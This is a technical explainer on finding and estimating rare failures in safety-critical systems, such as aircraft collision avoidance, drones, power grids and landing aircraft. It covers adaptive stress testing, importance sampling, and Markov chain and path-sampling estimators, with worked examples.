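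The near collisions usually had several causes. In the one with density 5.3 × 10^-18, the aircraft turned toward each other, which left less time to avoid a collision. One of them also changed its vertical speed twice before any advisory. The aircraft then crossed in altitude during the five seconds one pilot took to respond to advice to climb, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but too late. As with the drone, several modest disturbances combined to cause the failure, but here their timing mattered as well as their direction. If the aircraft had crossed a few seconds earlier, ACAS X might have advised a descent instead.

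Other failures involved a fast turn by one aircraft and a steep descent by the other, or a pilot who flew hard against an advisory before obeying it. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated toward another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. The most likely failure under the nominal model may therefore not be the most likely one in real flight.

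The three-aircraft search exposed a flaw in how aircraft coordinate. The systems set, pair by pair, which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were told to hold the same vertical speed, which kept them at similar altitudes as they converged. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

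### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Lee and colleagues looked for encounters where one system fails and the other does not by running two copies of the simulator, one with each system, on the same seeds. The agent earned rewards for a near collision in the first copy and for separation in the second. They searched 2,700 starting encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each, which gave 27,000 paths.

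| System that fails | System that avoids the near collision | Paths with a near collision | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Starting encounters are better evidence than paths, because paths from the same start can be variants of one another. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. This modestly supports ACAS X, though the ratio also depends on how easily the search finds each system's failures.

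Direct simulation gives a firmer answer. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which about 6 million encounters from the same radar model gave a near-collision probability of 2.2 × 10^-4 per encounter with TCAS and 1.7 × 10^-4 with ACAS X. The ACAS X figure corresponds to about 1,000 near collisions, enough for a relative error of around 3% if every encounter was weighted equally. Direct simulation was practical because the aircraft started close to a conflict, which made the failure probability far higher than 10^-11.

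The search showed what caused the failures behind those rates. ACAS X issues about half as many alerts as TCAS, partly because it waits longer to alert, and the delay can make a near collision more likely when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advice around the time the aircraft crossed in altitude. In one case, because the pilots responded late, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near collision. The findings became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted in September 2018.

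### Why the density of a path is not a probability

Lee and colleagues call the density of a failure path an "unnormalized measure of likelihood of occurrence". A density depends on the units of the disturbances, so 5.3 × 10^-18 is not the chance of a near collision. The drone's straight descent has a density of 1.7 × 10^-12 in metres. In centimetres it is 10^10 times lower, because each of the five steps contributes a factor of 100. The failure probability is 9.85 × 10^-12 in either unit, and it is close to the density in metres only by coincidence.

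Estimating the failure probability from the most likely failure path requires the volume of failing sequences around that path, weighted by their likelihood. A search for the single most likely path doesn't measure that volume. The path can still help with estimation, for instance by guiding where importance sampling draws its runs.

Densities can rank failures that involve the same disturbances over the same number of steps. The ranking is less reliable for runs of different lengths, such as near collisions at 36 and 48 seconds, because their densities are products of different numbers of factors. Run length also affects the search, because the choice of unit determines whether a longer run loses or gains reward. One undisturbed drone step adds −0.9 to the reward if the unit is a metre and +1.4 if it is ten metres.

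The search objective also leaves out how common the starting positions are. For one of the ACAS X failures, Lee and colleagues were unsure whether aircraft would ever get into the starting positions.

### Repeated failures

Once the agent finds a failure, it spends the rest of the search looking for more likely examples of the same kind, and the reward gives it no incentive to look for other kinds. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports a "tendency to repeatedly converge on single failures" in tests of driving software. Adding a reward for paths that differ from earlier ones produced a more varied set of failure paths.

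*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses simulations that are easy to run to select tests for a target system that is harder to test. It searches for failures that are both likely and different from one another. In driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

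### Two power grids with the same worst case

Even a perfect search for the most likely failure can miss a difference in risk between two systems. In *Same worst case, different risk*, Limkumnerd (2026) compared two versions of a standard test grid with 10 generators and 46 transmission lines. The versions differ in damping, which is how quickly the generators stop swinging after a disturbance. Limkumnerd adjusted the line ratings by about 1% so that the smallest disturbance able to overload a line carried 28 kilojoules in both grids.

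If disturbances are equally likely in every direction and small ones are more likely than large ones, this smallest disturbance is also the most likely cause of failure. A search for the most likely failure would therefore rate the two grids the same. But when Limkumnerd simulated disturbances of 220 kilojoules in 4,096 random directions, 50% overloaded a line in the weakly damped grid and 33% did in the strongly damped one. For disturbances between 100 and 250 kilojoules, the weakly damped grid was 1.5 to 1.9 times as likely to fail.

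The worst disturbance overloads a line 0.19 seconds after it hits, before damping has had much effect. Later swings load the lines in other ways, so disturbances that do no harm at first can still cause an overload. Strong damping prevents many of these later failures but barely changes the first one.

These failures are common, and the gap narrows as they become rarer. At 2.5 times the threshold energy, where about 2% of disturbances cause an overload, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Large deviation theory suggests the same pattern, since the most likely path increasingly determines the exponent and the other paths affect only the prefactor. The prefactor can still be important, as when adding a ceiling to the drone problem doubles the failure probability without changing the density of the most likely path.

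### Ships that steer toward a collision

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) later applied adaptive stress testing to shipping in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They tested a simulated ship whose collision avoidance system can respond to only one other vessel at a time. The agent steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. Tree search has to start again for every encounter, so they trained a neural network that can be reused on new traffic. The network keeps a memory of past observations to make up for the state it cannot observe.

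After training on 100 traffic situations, the network caused collisions in 68 of them. Five training runs averaged 66.8%, compared with 65.2% for a similar network without memory, so memory made little difference to the average. The experiment had no random-search baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from learning and how much from a weak collision avoidance system.

The 68% is an adversary's success rate, so it is a poor guide to how often such a ship would collide in ordinary traffic. The reward discourages abrupt course changes but includes no measured model of how other ships behave. The search therefore favours smooth paths to a collision, which may not be the most likely ones.

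The network had also adapted to the particular system it trained against. When Sitorus and colleagues made the ship avoid collisions by turning left instead of right, collisions fell from 68 to 19, then rose to 55 after they retrained the network on both versions. A developer who changed the avoidance system and reused the old network could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

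## An aircraft landing in gusts: importance sampling

Importance sampling can turn a failure path found by a search into an estimate of how often the system fails. It changes the distribution of the disturbances so that failures become common, then weights each run to correct for the change. Lipkis and Agogino tried it at NASA in 2023 on a simulated aircraft that drifts too far from the runway centreline in about four of every ten trillion landings.

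### How the weights work

Let q(x) be the proposal distribution, from which the tester draws runs in place of the nominal model m(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = ∫ f(x) m(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [m(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from q. The tester therefore draws n disturbance sequences from q, simulates each one, and computes

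p̂ = (1/n) Σ f(x_i) w(x_i), where w(x) = m(x) / q(x)

Safe runs still count as 0, but a failing run counts as its weight w instead of 1. If the proposal q makes some failure path a million times more likely, each occurrence of that path counts for a millionth. The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives nonzero density to every possible failure path.

Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) [∫ f(x) m(x)² / q(x) dx − p²]

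The integral becomes large if q(x) is very small on a failure path that is fairly likely under the nominal model. Dividing the bracket by p² gives V, the relative variance per run. Achieving a relative error of ε takes V/ε² runs. For naive Monte Carlo, V is about 1/p.

The variance is zero if q is the failure distribution f(x)m(x)/p, because every run then fails and has weight p. Those weights can't be computed without knowing p, so practical proposals only approximate the failure distribution. Its peak is the most likely failure path, so a simple approximation is to shift the nominal model so that it is centred on that path. The shifted model doesn't reproduce the shape of the failure distribution.

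### The drifting drone in 770 runs

The drone's most likely failure is a steady drop of 3 metres per step, so the proposal adds 3 metres of drop to every step and leaves the random variation as it was. The ratio of the two densities at one step is exp(4.5 − 3x_t), and the product over five steps depends only on the total drop S:

w = exp(22.5 − 3S)

About half the runs now fail. One that drops exactly 15 metres has a weight of 1.7 × 10^-10, and the weight shrinks by a factor of e for every further third of a metre. The integral in the variance formula can be solved exactly:

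∫ f(x) m(x)² / q(x) dx = e^45 [1 − Φ(30/√5)] ≈ 8.5 × 10^-22

This is 8.7 times p², so V is 7.7, and about 770 runs give a 10% relative error. Naive Monte Carlo needs 10^13.

The remaining variance comes from runs that drop too far. Failing runs under the proposal end an average of 1.8 metres past the limit, compared with 0.32 metres for real failures. The 17% of all runs that end within the first metre past the limit supply 96% of the estimate.

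Other shifts show how much the choice of proposal matters:

| Shift added to the drone's disturbances | Share of runs that fail | Relative variance per run | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive Monte Carlo) | 10^-11 | 10^11 | 10^13 |
| 2 m at every step | 1.3% | 126 | 12,600 |
| 3 m at every step | 50% | 7.7 | 770 |
| 4 m at every step | 99% | 90 | 9,000 |
| 15 m at the first step only | 50% | 10^79 | 10^81 |

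A one-metre error in the shift makes the estimate less efficient by a factor of 12 to 16, which is tolerable. Putting the whole shift into one step is far worse than not shifting at all, even though half the runs fail. Those runs fail through a sudden jolt that almost never happens under the nominal model, so their weights are tiny. A few hundred such runs would typically give an estimate more than 20 orders of magnitude too low.

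A high failure rate is poor evidence that a proposal distribution is good. In a test of the ACAS X version for small drones, Lipkis and Agogino trained an adversary that caused near collisions in 97% of runs. The adversary finds failures effectively, but the 97% figure doesn't show whether those failures resemble the ones that would occur by chance.

With a suitable shift, the number of runs needed hardly depends on how rare the failure is. If the drone failed only after dropping 21.8 metres, p would be about 10^-22, and a shift of 4.4 metres per step would need about 1,140 runs for the same accuracy. Gao (2025), in *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions*, derives a similar general result for continuous random processes, but uses a smooth function of the final state instead of a yes-or-no failure. As the noise shrinks, naive Monte Carlo needs exponentially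 more runs, and the best proposal removes that exponential growth. The best shift usually depends on the current state and the time left. Finding it means solving a differential equation, which is hard when the state has many dimensions.

### The landing aircraft

In the NASA problem, an aircraft approaches a runway over ten time steps while gusts push it sideways. It fails if it lands more than a set distance to either side of the centreline. Measured in units of that distance, its starting offset is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each gust moves it by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. The aircraft does nothing to correct its course, so the exact answer is again a short calculation:

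p = 2 [1 − Φ(1 / √(0.1² + 10 × 0.03²))] ≈ 4.02 × 10^-13

Naive Monte Carlo would need 2.5 trillion landings, on average, to see one failure.

A tree search finds failure paths from one starting position at a time. Lipkis and Agogino instead trained a neural network, which they call a failure policy, to find them from any position. Given the aircraft's position, the network returns the gust that best combines high likelihood with progress toward failure. After 25,000 training landings, it had learned both failure modes, pushing the aircraft further right if it was right of the centreline and further left if it was left.

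The policy always gives the same gust for the same position, so it needs some randomness before it can serve as a proposal. If π(s_t) is the policy's gust at state s_t, the proposal for the actual gust is

q(x_t | s_t) = 0.05 m(x_t) + 0.95 m(x_t − π(s_t))

At each step there is a 5% chance of an ordinary gust and a 95% chance of an ordinary gust plus the policy's push.

Ten million landings drawn this way gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10^-13, 19% too low, with an estimated standard deviation of 1.38 × 10^-13. Getting the order of magnitude right is a considerable success for a probability this small. The uncertainty is still large, because an interval of three standard deviations around the estimate extends below zero and so gives no positive lower limit on p.

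### Why ten million landings were not enough

With shifted sampling, the drone problem needed only 770 runs for a 10% error, and the landing problem is hardly more complicated. Much of the difference in the number of runs seems to come from the starting offset, which the published algorithm draws from its ordinary distribution while shifting only the gusts.

The starting offset accounts for 53% of the variance in the landing position, so it also accounts for 53% of the deviation in the most likely failure. Failing landings start, on average, 5.4 standard deviations from the centreline. A start at least that far out occurs about once in 12 million landings, so a sample of ten million may contain none.

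If the gusts were drawn from the ideal proposal for each starting position, every run would return the exact failure probability for its start, and the only remaining variance would come from differences between starts. That variance alone makes V about 10^8 for this problem. With ten million runs, the relative error is at least 3.2, which is a standard deviation of about 1.3 × 10^-12, or nine times the reported value.

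The reported standard deviation is much smaller because Lipkis and Agogino had to estimate it from the same ten million runs. Most of the true variance comes from starts about seven standard deviations out, which occur once in several hundred billion landings. A sample without any of them can't show how much they add to the variance. Most repeats of the experiment would probably give an estimate that is too low, and a rare one would give an estimate that is far too high, so getting within 19% of the answer involved some luck.

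Lipkis and Agogino suggest a larger sample as the most immediate remedy. With this algorithm, a 10% error would take at least ten billion runs. Treating the starting offset as an eleventh disturbance and shifting it too would take far fewer runs. Moving the start by 0.53 and each gust by 0.047, to the right in half the runs and to the left in the other half, would reach a 10% error in about 840 runs.

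### Covering both sides of the runway

A proposal that pushes runs only to the right will, in practice, miss the failures on the left. In the landing problem, its estimate would be 2.0 × 10^-13, half the true value, with an error bar of just 3% after ten thousand runs. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because a run pushed right could by chance end up too far left. But this would happen only about once in 10^47 runs, too rarely to correct the estimate in practice.

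To cover both sides, the simulator has to choose a side once per run and keep to it. If q_R and q_L are the proposals for the two sides and each supplies half the runs, the weight of a failing run is

w(x) = m(x) / [½ q_R(x) + ½ q_L(x)]

whichever side the simulator chose. Choosing a side afresh at every step would destroy the time correlation that causes the failure, because pushes to the left and right would mostly cancel. Only one run in 512 would push all ten gusts the same way. The learned policy avoids this problem because the aircraft's position serves as a memory. Once the aircraft is well to the right, every later push is to the right as well.

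The same distinction applies to the 5% of ordinary gusts, which Lipkis and Agogino include to limit the weights. Because they mix at each step, each step can multiply the weight by at most 1/0.05, or 20. Over ten steps the limit is 20^10, or about 10^13, which is too large to be useful. If 5% of whole runs came from the nominal model instead, the weight of a whole run could not exceed 20. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) mixes whole draws of a system's starting conditions in this way, and the cap makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on p that holds for a finite number of runs.

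Mixing in runs from the nominal model doesn't help find failures on a side that sampling has missed. Under that model, landings fail on the left once in five trillion runs, so making 5% of the runs nominal adds practically nothing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* reports no benefit from this mixing in its own tests, and suggests one reason may be that the nominal runs never failed.

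### Weights that multiply over many steps

The weight of a run is a product with one factor per step, so small errors in the proposal compound. If the failure distribution is Gaussian with the same spread as the proposal, and the proposal's centre is off by 0.3 standard deviations at every step, the relative variance over T steps is e^(0.09T) − 1. That is about 1.5 over 10 steps, which is excellent, but 66 million over 200.

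When this happens, a few runs carry nearly all the weight. Most sets of runs include none of them and give an estimate that is too low. Lipkis and Agogino report that partly trained policies consistently underestimate the failure probability, and that accuracy tends to fall over long runs. A tester can check for uneven weights by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², over the failing runs. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because the calculation includes only the failures that the proposal found.

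### Learning a proposal from the system's state

Other methods train the proposal to match the whole failure distribution instead of its peak, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* trains a neural network that takes the current state and returns a distribution for the next disturbance. Early in training almost no runs fail, so the method relaxes the definition of failure until a fixed share of runs meet it, then tightens the definition as the proposal improves.

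The test problem is an inverted pendulum, which can fall left or right within 20 steps. With continuous torques, p is 1.96 × 10^-5, and each trial used 50,000 runs. A single proposal usually found failures in only one direction. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, but their standard deviation across ten trials was only two percentage points, so comparing the trials would not have revealed the error. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction, the average error fell to 10%. The method failed in early experiments with many disturbances per step.

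*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* changed how the proposal is trained. Its method keeps a set of paths, draws possible replacements from the current proposal, and accepts or rejects each one according to its weight, using a smoothed definition of failure so that near misses also count. It then refits the proposal to the resulting set. The proposal is still a single Gaussian at each step, but its centre and spread depend on the state. On the pendulum, it learned to push in whichever direction the rod was already leaning, which was enough to cover failures on both sides.

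The 2024 experiments compared the methods on four simulators, with ten trials of 50,000 runs for each:

| Test problem | Failure probability | Steps | Disturbances per step | Average error, naive Monte Carlo | Average error, 2022 method | Average error, 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 20 | 1 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 × 10^-5 | 100 | 5 | 28% | 41% | 9% |
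| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 40 | 1 | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10^-5 | 200 | 6 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

The 2022 method did worse than naive Monte Carlo on every problem except the pendulum, so a learned proposal doesn't guarantee an improvement. The F-16 result is the most encouraging for long runs. In that problem, a diving jet has to level its wings and then pull up while its orientation and rotation readings contain errors. The trained proposal increases the error in the roll reading just before the pull-up, which delays the manoeuvre. A proposal that ignores the state can't time its disturbances this way, and the one in the comparison had an average error of 113%.

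The reference values in these comparisons are estimates from ten million naive runs. The pendulum failed in about 200 of them, which gives its reference value an uncertainty of 7%, so the 6% error could be partly an error in the reference. The need for reference values also helps explain why these tests stop at failure probabilities near 10^-5, a million times the drone's.

### Proposals in a transformed space

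In *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a normalizing flow on a simulation's outcomes, such as the final position and speed of a car. The flow is a neural network that converts the complicated distribution of these outcomes into a simple Gaussian, and it can also run in reverse. Kruse et al. then look for a proposal in the Gaussian space, where a Gaussian mixture is easier to fit.

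This reduced the error on all three of their test systems. With the same fitting method, the underestimate for a cornering racecar shrank from 96% to 4%. For a simulated F-16 it shrank only from 100% to 61%, with almost no variation between trials. For a small robot, a 92% underestimate became a 46% overestimate, possibly because they approximate the failure region with an ellipsoid, which can include safe outcomes.

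None of the three failures is rare, with probabilities between 0.004 and 0.007. The million flights used to train the F-16's flow would contain about 4,300 failures, enough to estimate the probability to within 2% by counting. The results support the idea that the transformation makes proposals easier to fit, but they don't show that it reduces the amount of simulation needed.

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) tests much smaller probabilities. Its proposal distribution has several components that share one flow, and training pushes them apart so that they don't all settle on the same failure mode. In a test with 100 random inputs and p = 3.4 × 10^-7, 72,000 evaluations gave estimates with a spread of 6%. Naive Monte Carlo would have a 2% chance of producing even one failure in that many runs. With 300 inputs, the spread rose to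 13%.

The number of components still matters. When the failure region had four separate pieces, the error was 38% with two components, even with the largest training batches, and 1.4% with four. Helal and Elvira recommend using as many components as there are failure modes, but a tester of a black-box system may not know that number. They also tested only on mathematical formulas, with no controller that reacts over time.

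### Proposals that fit too well

Training a proposal on failures can also make it too narrow. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 4. The failures cluster just above 4, so the best-fitting Gaussian has a variance of only 0.047. Far above 4, its density falls much faster than the nominal density, so the weights grow without limit. The estimate has infinite variance whenever the proposal's variance is below 0.5.

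The drone has the same problem, because the variance of the total drop among failing runs is only 2% of its nominal value. A Gaussian fitted to those failures would appear to match them very well, but importance sampling with it would give an estimate with infinite variance. The 3-metre shift is safe because it keeps the nominal variance.

Lorek and colleagues prove that importance sampling from a Gaussian mixture gives an estimate with finite variance if every component's variance, in every direction, is more than half the nominal variance. They tested the first stage of their method with and without this constraint on seven problems, with 20 trials each and probabilities from about 5 × 10^-6 to 4 × 10^-3. Zero or no finite number was returned in 99 of the 140 trials without the constraint and in none with it. The proof assumes that the nominal model is Gaussian, and Lorek and colleagues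 stress that a finite variance can still be too large for the estimate to be useful.

In their 2023 slides, Lipkis and Agogino instead propose using the failure policy to start a Markov chain that samples the failure distribution itself, which avoids the unstable weights.

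## The drone again: estimation with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Lipkis and Agogino (2025) replaced importance sampling with a Markov chain that samples the failure distribution directly, then used a technique from physics to estimate the failure probability. They tested the method on the drifting drone, whose exact failure probability is 9.85 × 10^-12.

### A chain of failing flights

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. Here each item is a complete failure path. Reinforcement learning supplies the first path. For the drone, a tree search over random seeds used 100,000 simulated flights and found paths close to the steady descent of 3 metres per step.

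The chain then grows by the Metropolis rule:

1. Take the current failure path x and add a random change to every disturbance. Lipkis and Agogino draw the changes from the nominal model, so each of the drone's five steps changes by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre.
2. Simulate the new path x′. If it is safe, reject it.
3. If it fails, accept it with probability m(x′)/m(x), or always if it is more likely than x.
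4. Record the new path if the chain accepted it. Otherwise record the old one again.

Suppose the drone's chain is at the straight descent and the candidate drops are 2.5, 3.5, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.9 metres. They add up to 15.1 metres, so the flight fails. Their sum of squares is 46.15, compared with 45 for the straight descent, so the chain accepts the candidate with probability e^(−0.575), or 56%.

This rule makes the chain visit failure paths in proportion to their likelihood. If path A is twice as likely as path B, the chain accepts every proposed move from B to A but only half of those from A to B. Moves in the two directions balance only when the chain spends twice as long at A. On the drone, the chain accepts about 6% of candidates once it has settled. Slightly more than half of all candidates fail, but most of those drop further than they need to for a failure and are much less likely than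 the current path.

A chain like this can't find failures by itself. Safe paths all have zero density under the failure distribution, so if the chain starts on one, the density gives no basis for choosing between safe candidates. A chain that starts on an extremely unlikely failure, such as a single drop of 15 metres, must first move toward more typical ones. Statisticians call this phase burn-in and usually discard its samples. Lipkis and Agogino run the search first because starting at the most likely failure path shortens burn-in.

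### Recovering the probability

The Metropolis rule uses only the ratio m(x′)/m(x), so p cancels. The chain can therefore run when p is unknown, but running it doesn't give an estimate of p. For example, if a drone stays on the ground on a random half of its days, its chance of failing on a given day halves, but the distribution of its failing flights stays the same.

In principle, the samples and the nominal model together determine p. The failure distribution has density m(x)/p at any failure path x, so one could estimate that density from how tightly the samples cluster around x, then divide m(x) by the estimate to get p. This is feasible with a single disturbance, as Lipkis and Agogino point out, but with many disturbances hardly any samples fall near a given path.

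Lipkis and Agogino instead use path sampling, which turns the nominal model gradually into the failure distribution and tracks how the total probability shrinks along the way. Let d(x) be a run's distance to failure, and penalise each run according to that distance:

q_s(x) = e^(−s d(x)) m(x)

With no penalty (s = 0), this is the nominal model. As s grows, safe runs lose weight, and in the limit only runs with d(x) = 0 remain, which leaves f(x)m(x). Let z(s) be the integral of q_s over all disturbance sequences. Then z starts at 1 and falls to p. Differentiating its logarithm gives

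d ln z(s) / ds = (1/z(s)) ∫ −d(x) e^(−s d(x)) m(x) dx = −E_s[d(X)]

where E_s is the average over runs drawn from q_s after rescaling it to sum to one. Adding up the changes from no penalty to an infinite one gives

ln p = −∫ E_s[d(X)] ds, for s from 0 to ∞

So −ln p is the area under a curve that plots the average distance to failure against the penalty. A Metropolis chain can measure each point on the curve. It works as before, except that it compares values of q_s instead of m, so it can accept safe runs.

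For the drone, let d be the height left above the limit at the end of the flight. A penalty s moves the average drop to about 5s metres, so the average of d falls in nearly a straight line from 15 metres at s = 0 toward zero at s = 3. The triangle under that line has an area of 22.5, which is also the exponent for the most likely failure path. The real curve flattens into a long tail instead of reaching zero at s = 3, which adds about 2.84 to the area. The total area is 25.34, so the failure probability is e^(−25.34).

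Lipkis and Agogino replace s with a variable θ that runs from 0 to 1, where s = −β/ln θ and β is a scaling constant. The formula becomes

ln p = −∫ E_θ[β d(X)] / (θ (ln θ)²) dθ, for θ from 0 to 1

The method draws θ uniformly at random, runs a chain for each value, and averages the results. It relies on an identity that physicists use to compute differences in free energy. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, brought the identity to statisticians, several of whom had rediscovered it. They note that averages of logarithms are generally more stable than averages of ratios, which is the main reason to use the method for very small probabilities.

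### The estimate and its error

For the drone, Lipkis and Agogino set β to 1/15 per metre and ran 10,000 chains of 1,000 steps each. This took ten million flights, in addition to the 100,000 used for the search. They estimated ln p at −25.480, with a standard error of 0.575. The true value is −25.343.

In ordinary units, the estimate is 8.6 × 10^-12, which is 13% too low. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side on the log scale, which is a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.575) = 3.1 either way, so it runs from 2.8 × 10^-12 to 2.7 × 10^-11. Naive Monte Carlo would need around 3 × 10^11 flights for the same accuracy, about 30,000 times as many as this method used. Importance sampling does much better, needing only 770 runs for a 10% error, but this assumes the tester already has a proposal with the right shape.

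Nearly all of the standard error comes from drawing θ at random. Even if every chain's average distance were exact, 10,000 random values of θ would give a standard error of about 0.55. The values being averaged vary widely, and about two-thirds of their total comes from the 10% of draws with θ above 0.9. Spacing the values of θ evenly would remove most of this error without any extra flights.

Malnati, Kralj and Olum (2026) make the same point about randomly drawn values in *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration*, which is about comparing statistical models. They recommend a fixed set of values, packed most densely where the samples vary most. This reduced the spread of their estimates by a factor of 2.7 in a test problem. Interpolating the curve between neighbouring values introduces an error, but they show that taking one sample at each of very many values makes this error negligible.

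### Why the estimates run high

Lipkis and Agogino repeated the drone experiment with 1,000 random seeds. For each repetition they computed a z-score, the error in ln p divided by the estimated standard error. The z-scores averaged 0.695, when they should average zero, and had a standard deviation of 1.023. A typical repetition therefore overestimates ln p by about 0.4, which makes the failure probability about 1.5 times too high. With z-scores like these, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 89% of the time. When the interval misses, it is nearly always too high, which is safer than underestimating the failure probability.

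Lipkis and Agogino do not explain the bias. They note that 0.695 is close to ln 2, suggest that the average may converge to ln 2, and call for a formal analysis. Two features of their algorithm seem likely to cause much of the bias.

The first is that every chain begins at the failure path, where the distance is zero, and the algorithm keeps all 1,000 steps. The early steps record distances that are too short, which makes p look larger. On the drone, each chain should lose the equivalent of roughly ten steps, or 1% of its length, which gives an error of about 0.25 in ln p (1% of 25). Malnati and colleagues warn of the same kind of bias when a chain hasn't had time to settle, and they sweep through their values once in each direction to reduce it.

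The formula is also unreliable when θ is close to zero, because θ appears in the denominator. Values of θ below 10^-4 contribute about 0.1 to −ln p, but 10,000 draws include only one such value on average, and often none. Most estimates of p therefore miss some of this contribution and come out too high, while an occasional very small θ makes an estimate far too low. The variance is infinite, so the estimates don't approach the normal distribution that Lipkis and Agogino expect.

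Together the two effects come to about 0.35, close to the observed 0.4, though both figures are rough. Discarding the first hundred steps of every chain would be an easy test of this explanation. If it is right, the resemblance to ln 2 is a coincidence. Running more chains of the same length would then shrink the standard error but not the start-up bias, so the average z-score would grow.

### A multirotor with a sign error

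Unlike the drone, Lipkis and Agogino's second example has a working controller, though a buggy one. A multirotor has to hover at the centre of a square that extends 1 unit in each direction, while pointing the same way. At every time step, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it along each axis. It fails if it leaves the square.

To keep its heading, the multirotor can correct only one coordinate at a time. The controller picks whichever of x and y is further from zero and applies a correction with a gain of 0.25. To avoid constant jittering, it should do nothing very close to the centre. The engineer meant to define that quiet zone as a small diamond, |x| + |y| < 0.05, but wrote a minus sign:

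| |x| − |y| | < 0.05

This condition holds wherever x and y are about equally far from zero. The quiet zone therefore runs along both diagonals to the corners, forming four corridors where the controller does nothing.

The bug is hard to notice because the corridors are only about 0.07 wide, less than the typical size of one disturbance. Even from the middle of a corridor, one step of noise carries the multirotor out about 72% of the time, and the controller then pushes it back toward the centre. The multirotor fails through a corridor only if the disturbances keep pushing it outward and push x and y by nearly equal amounts. A tester who pushed the vehicle along one axis at a time would see the controller correct it every time.

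Ten million naive runs produced no failures, which shows only that p is probably below 3 × 10^-7. For the search, Lipkis and Agogino trained a neural network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for about 10,000 runs. The network learned to push the multirotor outward along the corridors, although it had no access to the controller's code. The Metropolis chain then produced a large set of failing trajectories over ten million further runs. Some asymmetries left over from the network were visible in them but faded as the chain went on.

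The result shows how the multirotor fails, but not how often. Lipkis and Agogino did not apply path sampling to this example. An engineer could use the plotted trajectories to find the sign error, but not to tell whether it causes a failure once in ten million flights or once in a trillion.

### Crossing from one corridor to another

The four corridors are separate failure modes, and a chain that starts in one may never reach the others. Judging from the training figures, each run has about ten steps. For a chain to move from the upper right corridor to the lower right one, the sum of the vertical disturbances has to change from about +1 to about −1. A single proposal changes this sum by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a change of 2 is 6.3 standard deviations. Only about one proposal in eight billion makes a change that large, and most of those would not produce a failing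 run.

The chain could also cross gradually, through runs that leave the square between two corridors. Those runs have to overcome the controller. The most likely ten-step path straight along one axis has a density more than 100,000 times lower than the most likely path along a diagonal. The narrowness of the corridors offsets some of this difference, so finding out how often a chain crosses would take an experiment.

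Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that chains can stay trapped in one region and give inaccurate failure probabilities. Their method keeps samples in several directions at each stage on the way to failure. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) run many chains from different starting points in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*. For a simulated lunar lander with several isolated failure modes, they used 30 chains and chose each starting point with a separate search.

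Starting chains in all four corridors would be easy here, because the trained network can generate a path in each. But the number of samples from each corridor would then reflect how many chains started there, not how likely the corridor is. Equal numbers of chains would work for the multirotor, because its corridors are mirror images and equally likely, but would give the wrong mix of failures if one corridor were wider than the others.

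This problem affects path sampling less than one might expect. At low penalties, the chains move freely and visit every direction. At high penalties they get stuck, but if the corridors are mirror images, the average distance is the same in all of them and the estimate of p is still correct. If the corridors were unequal, the stuck chains would give the average distance for only one corridor, and the estimate would be wrong.

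### Neural bridge sampling

A population of runs that starts from the nominal model has a better chance of reaching several failure modes than one chain that starts at a known failure. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, move such a population toward failure in stages. They use the same exponential penalty on distance as Lipkis and Agogino, but they choose a limited number of penalty levels as they go:

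1. Draw 1,000 runs from the nominal model.
2. Raise the penalty until z, the total probability that remains, falls to about 30% of its previous value.
3. Resample the population in proportion to the new weights, so that runs closer to failure get copied and others disappear.
4. Move every run through eight steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This is a Metropolis method that uses the gradient of the distance, meaning how much each disturbance affects it, to propose large changes that still have a good chance of acceptance.
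5. Train a normalizing flow to turn the population into a standard Gaussian.
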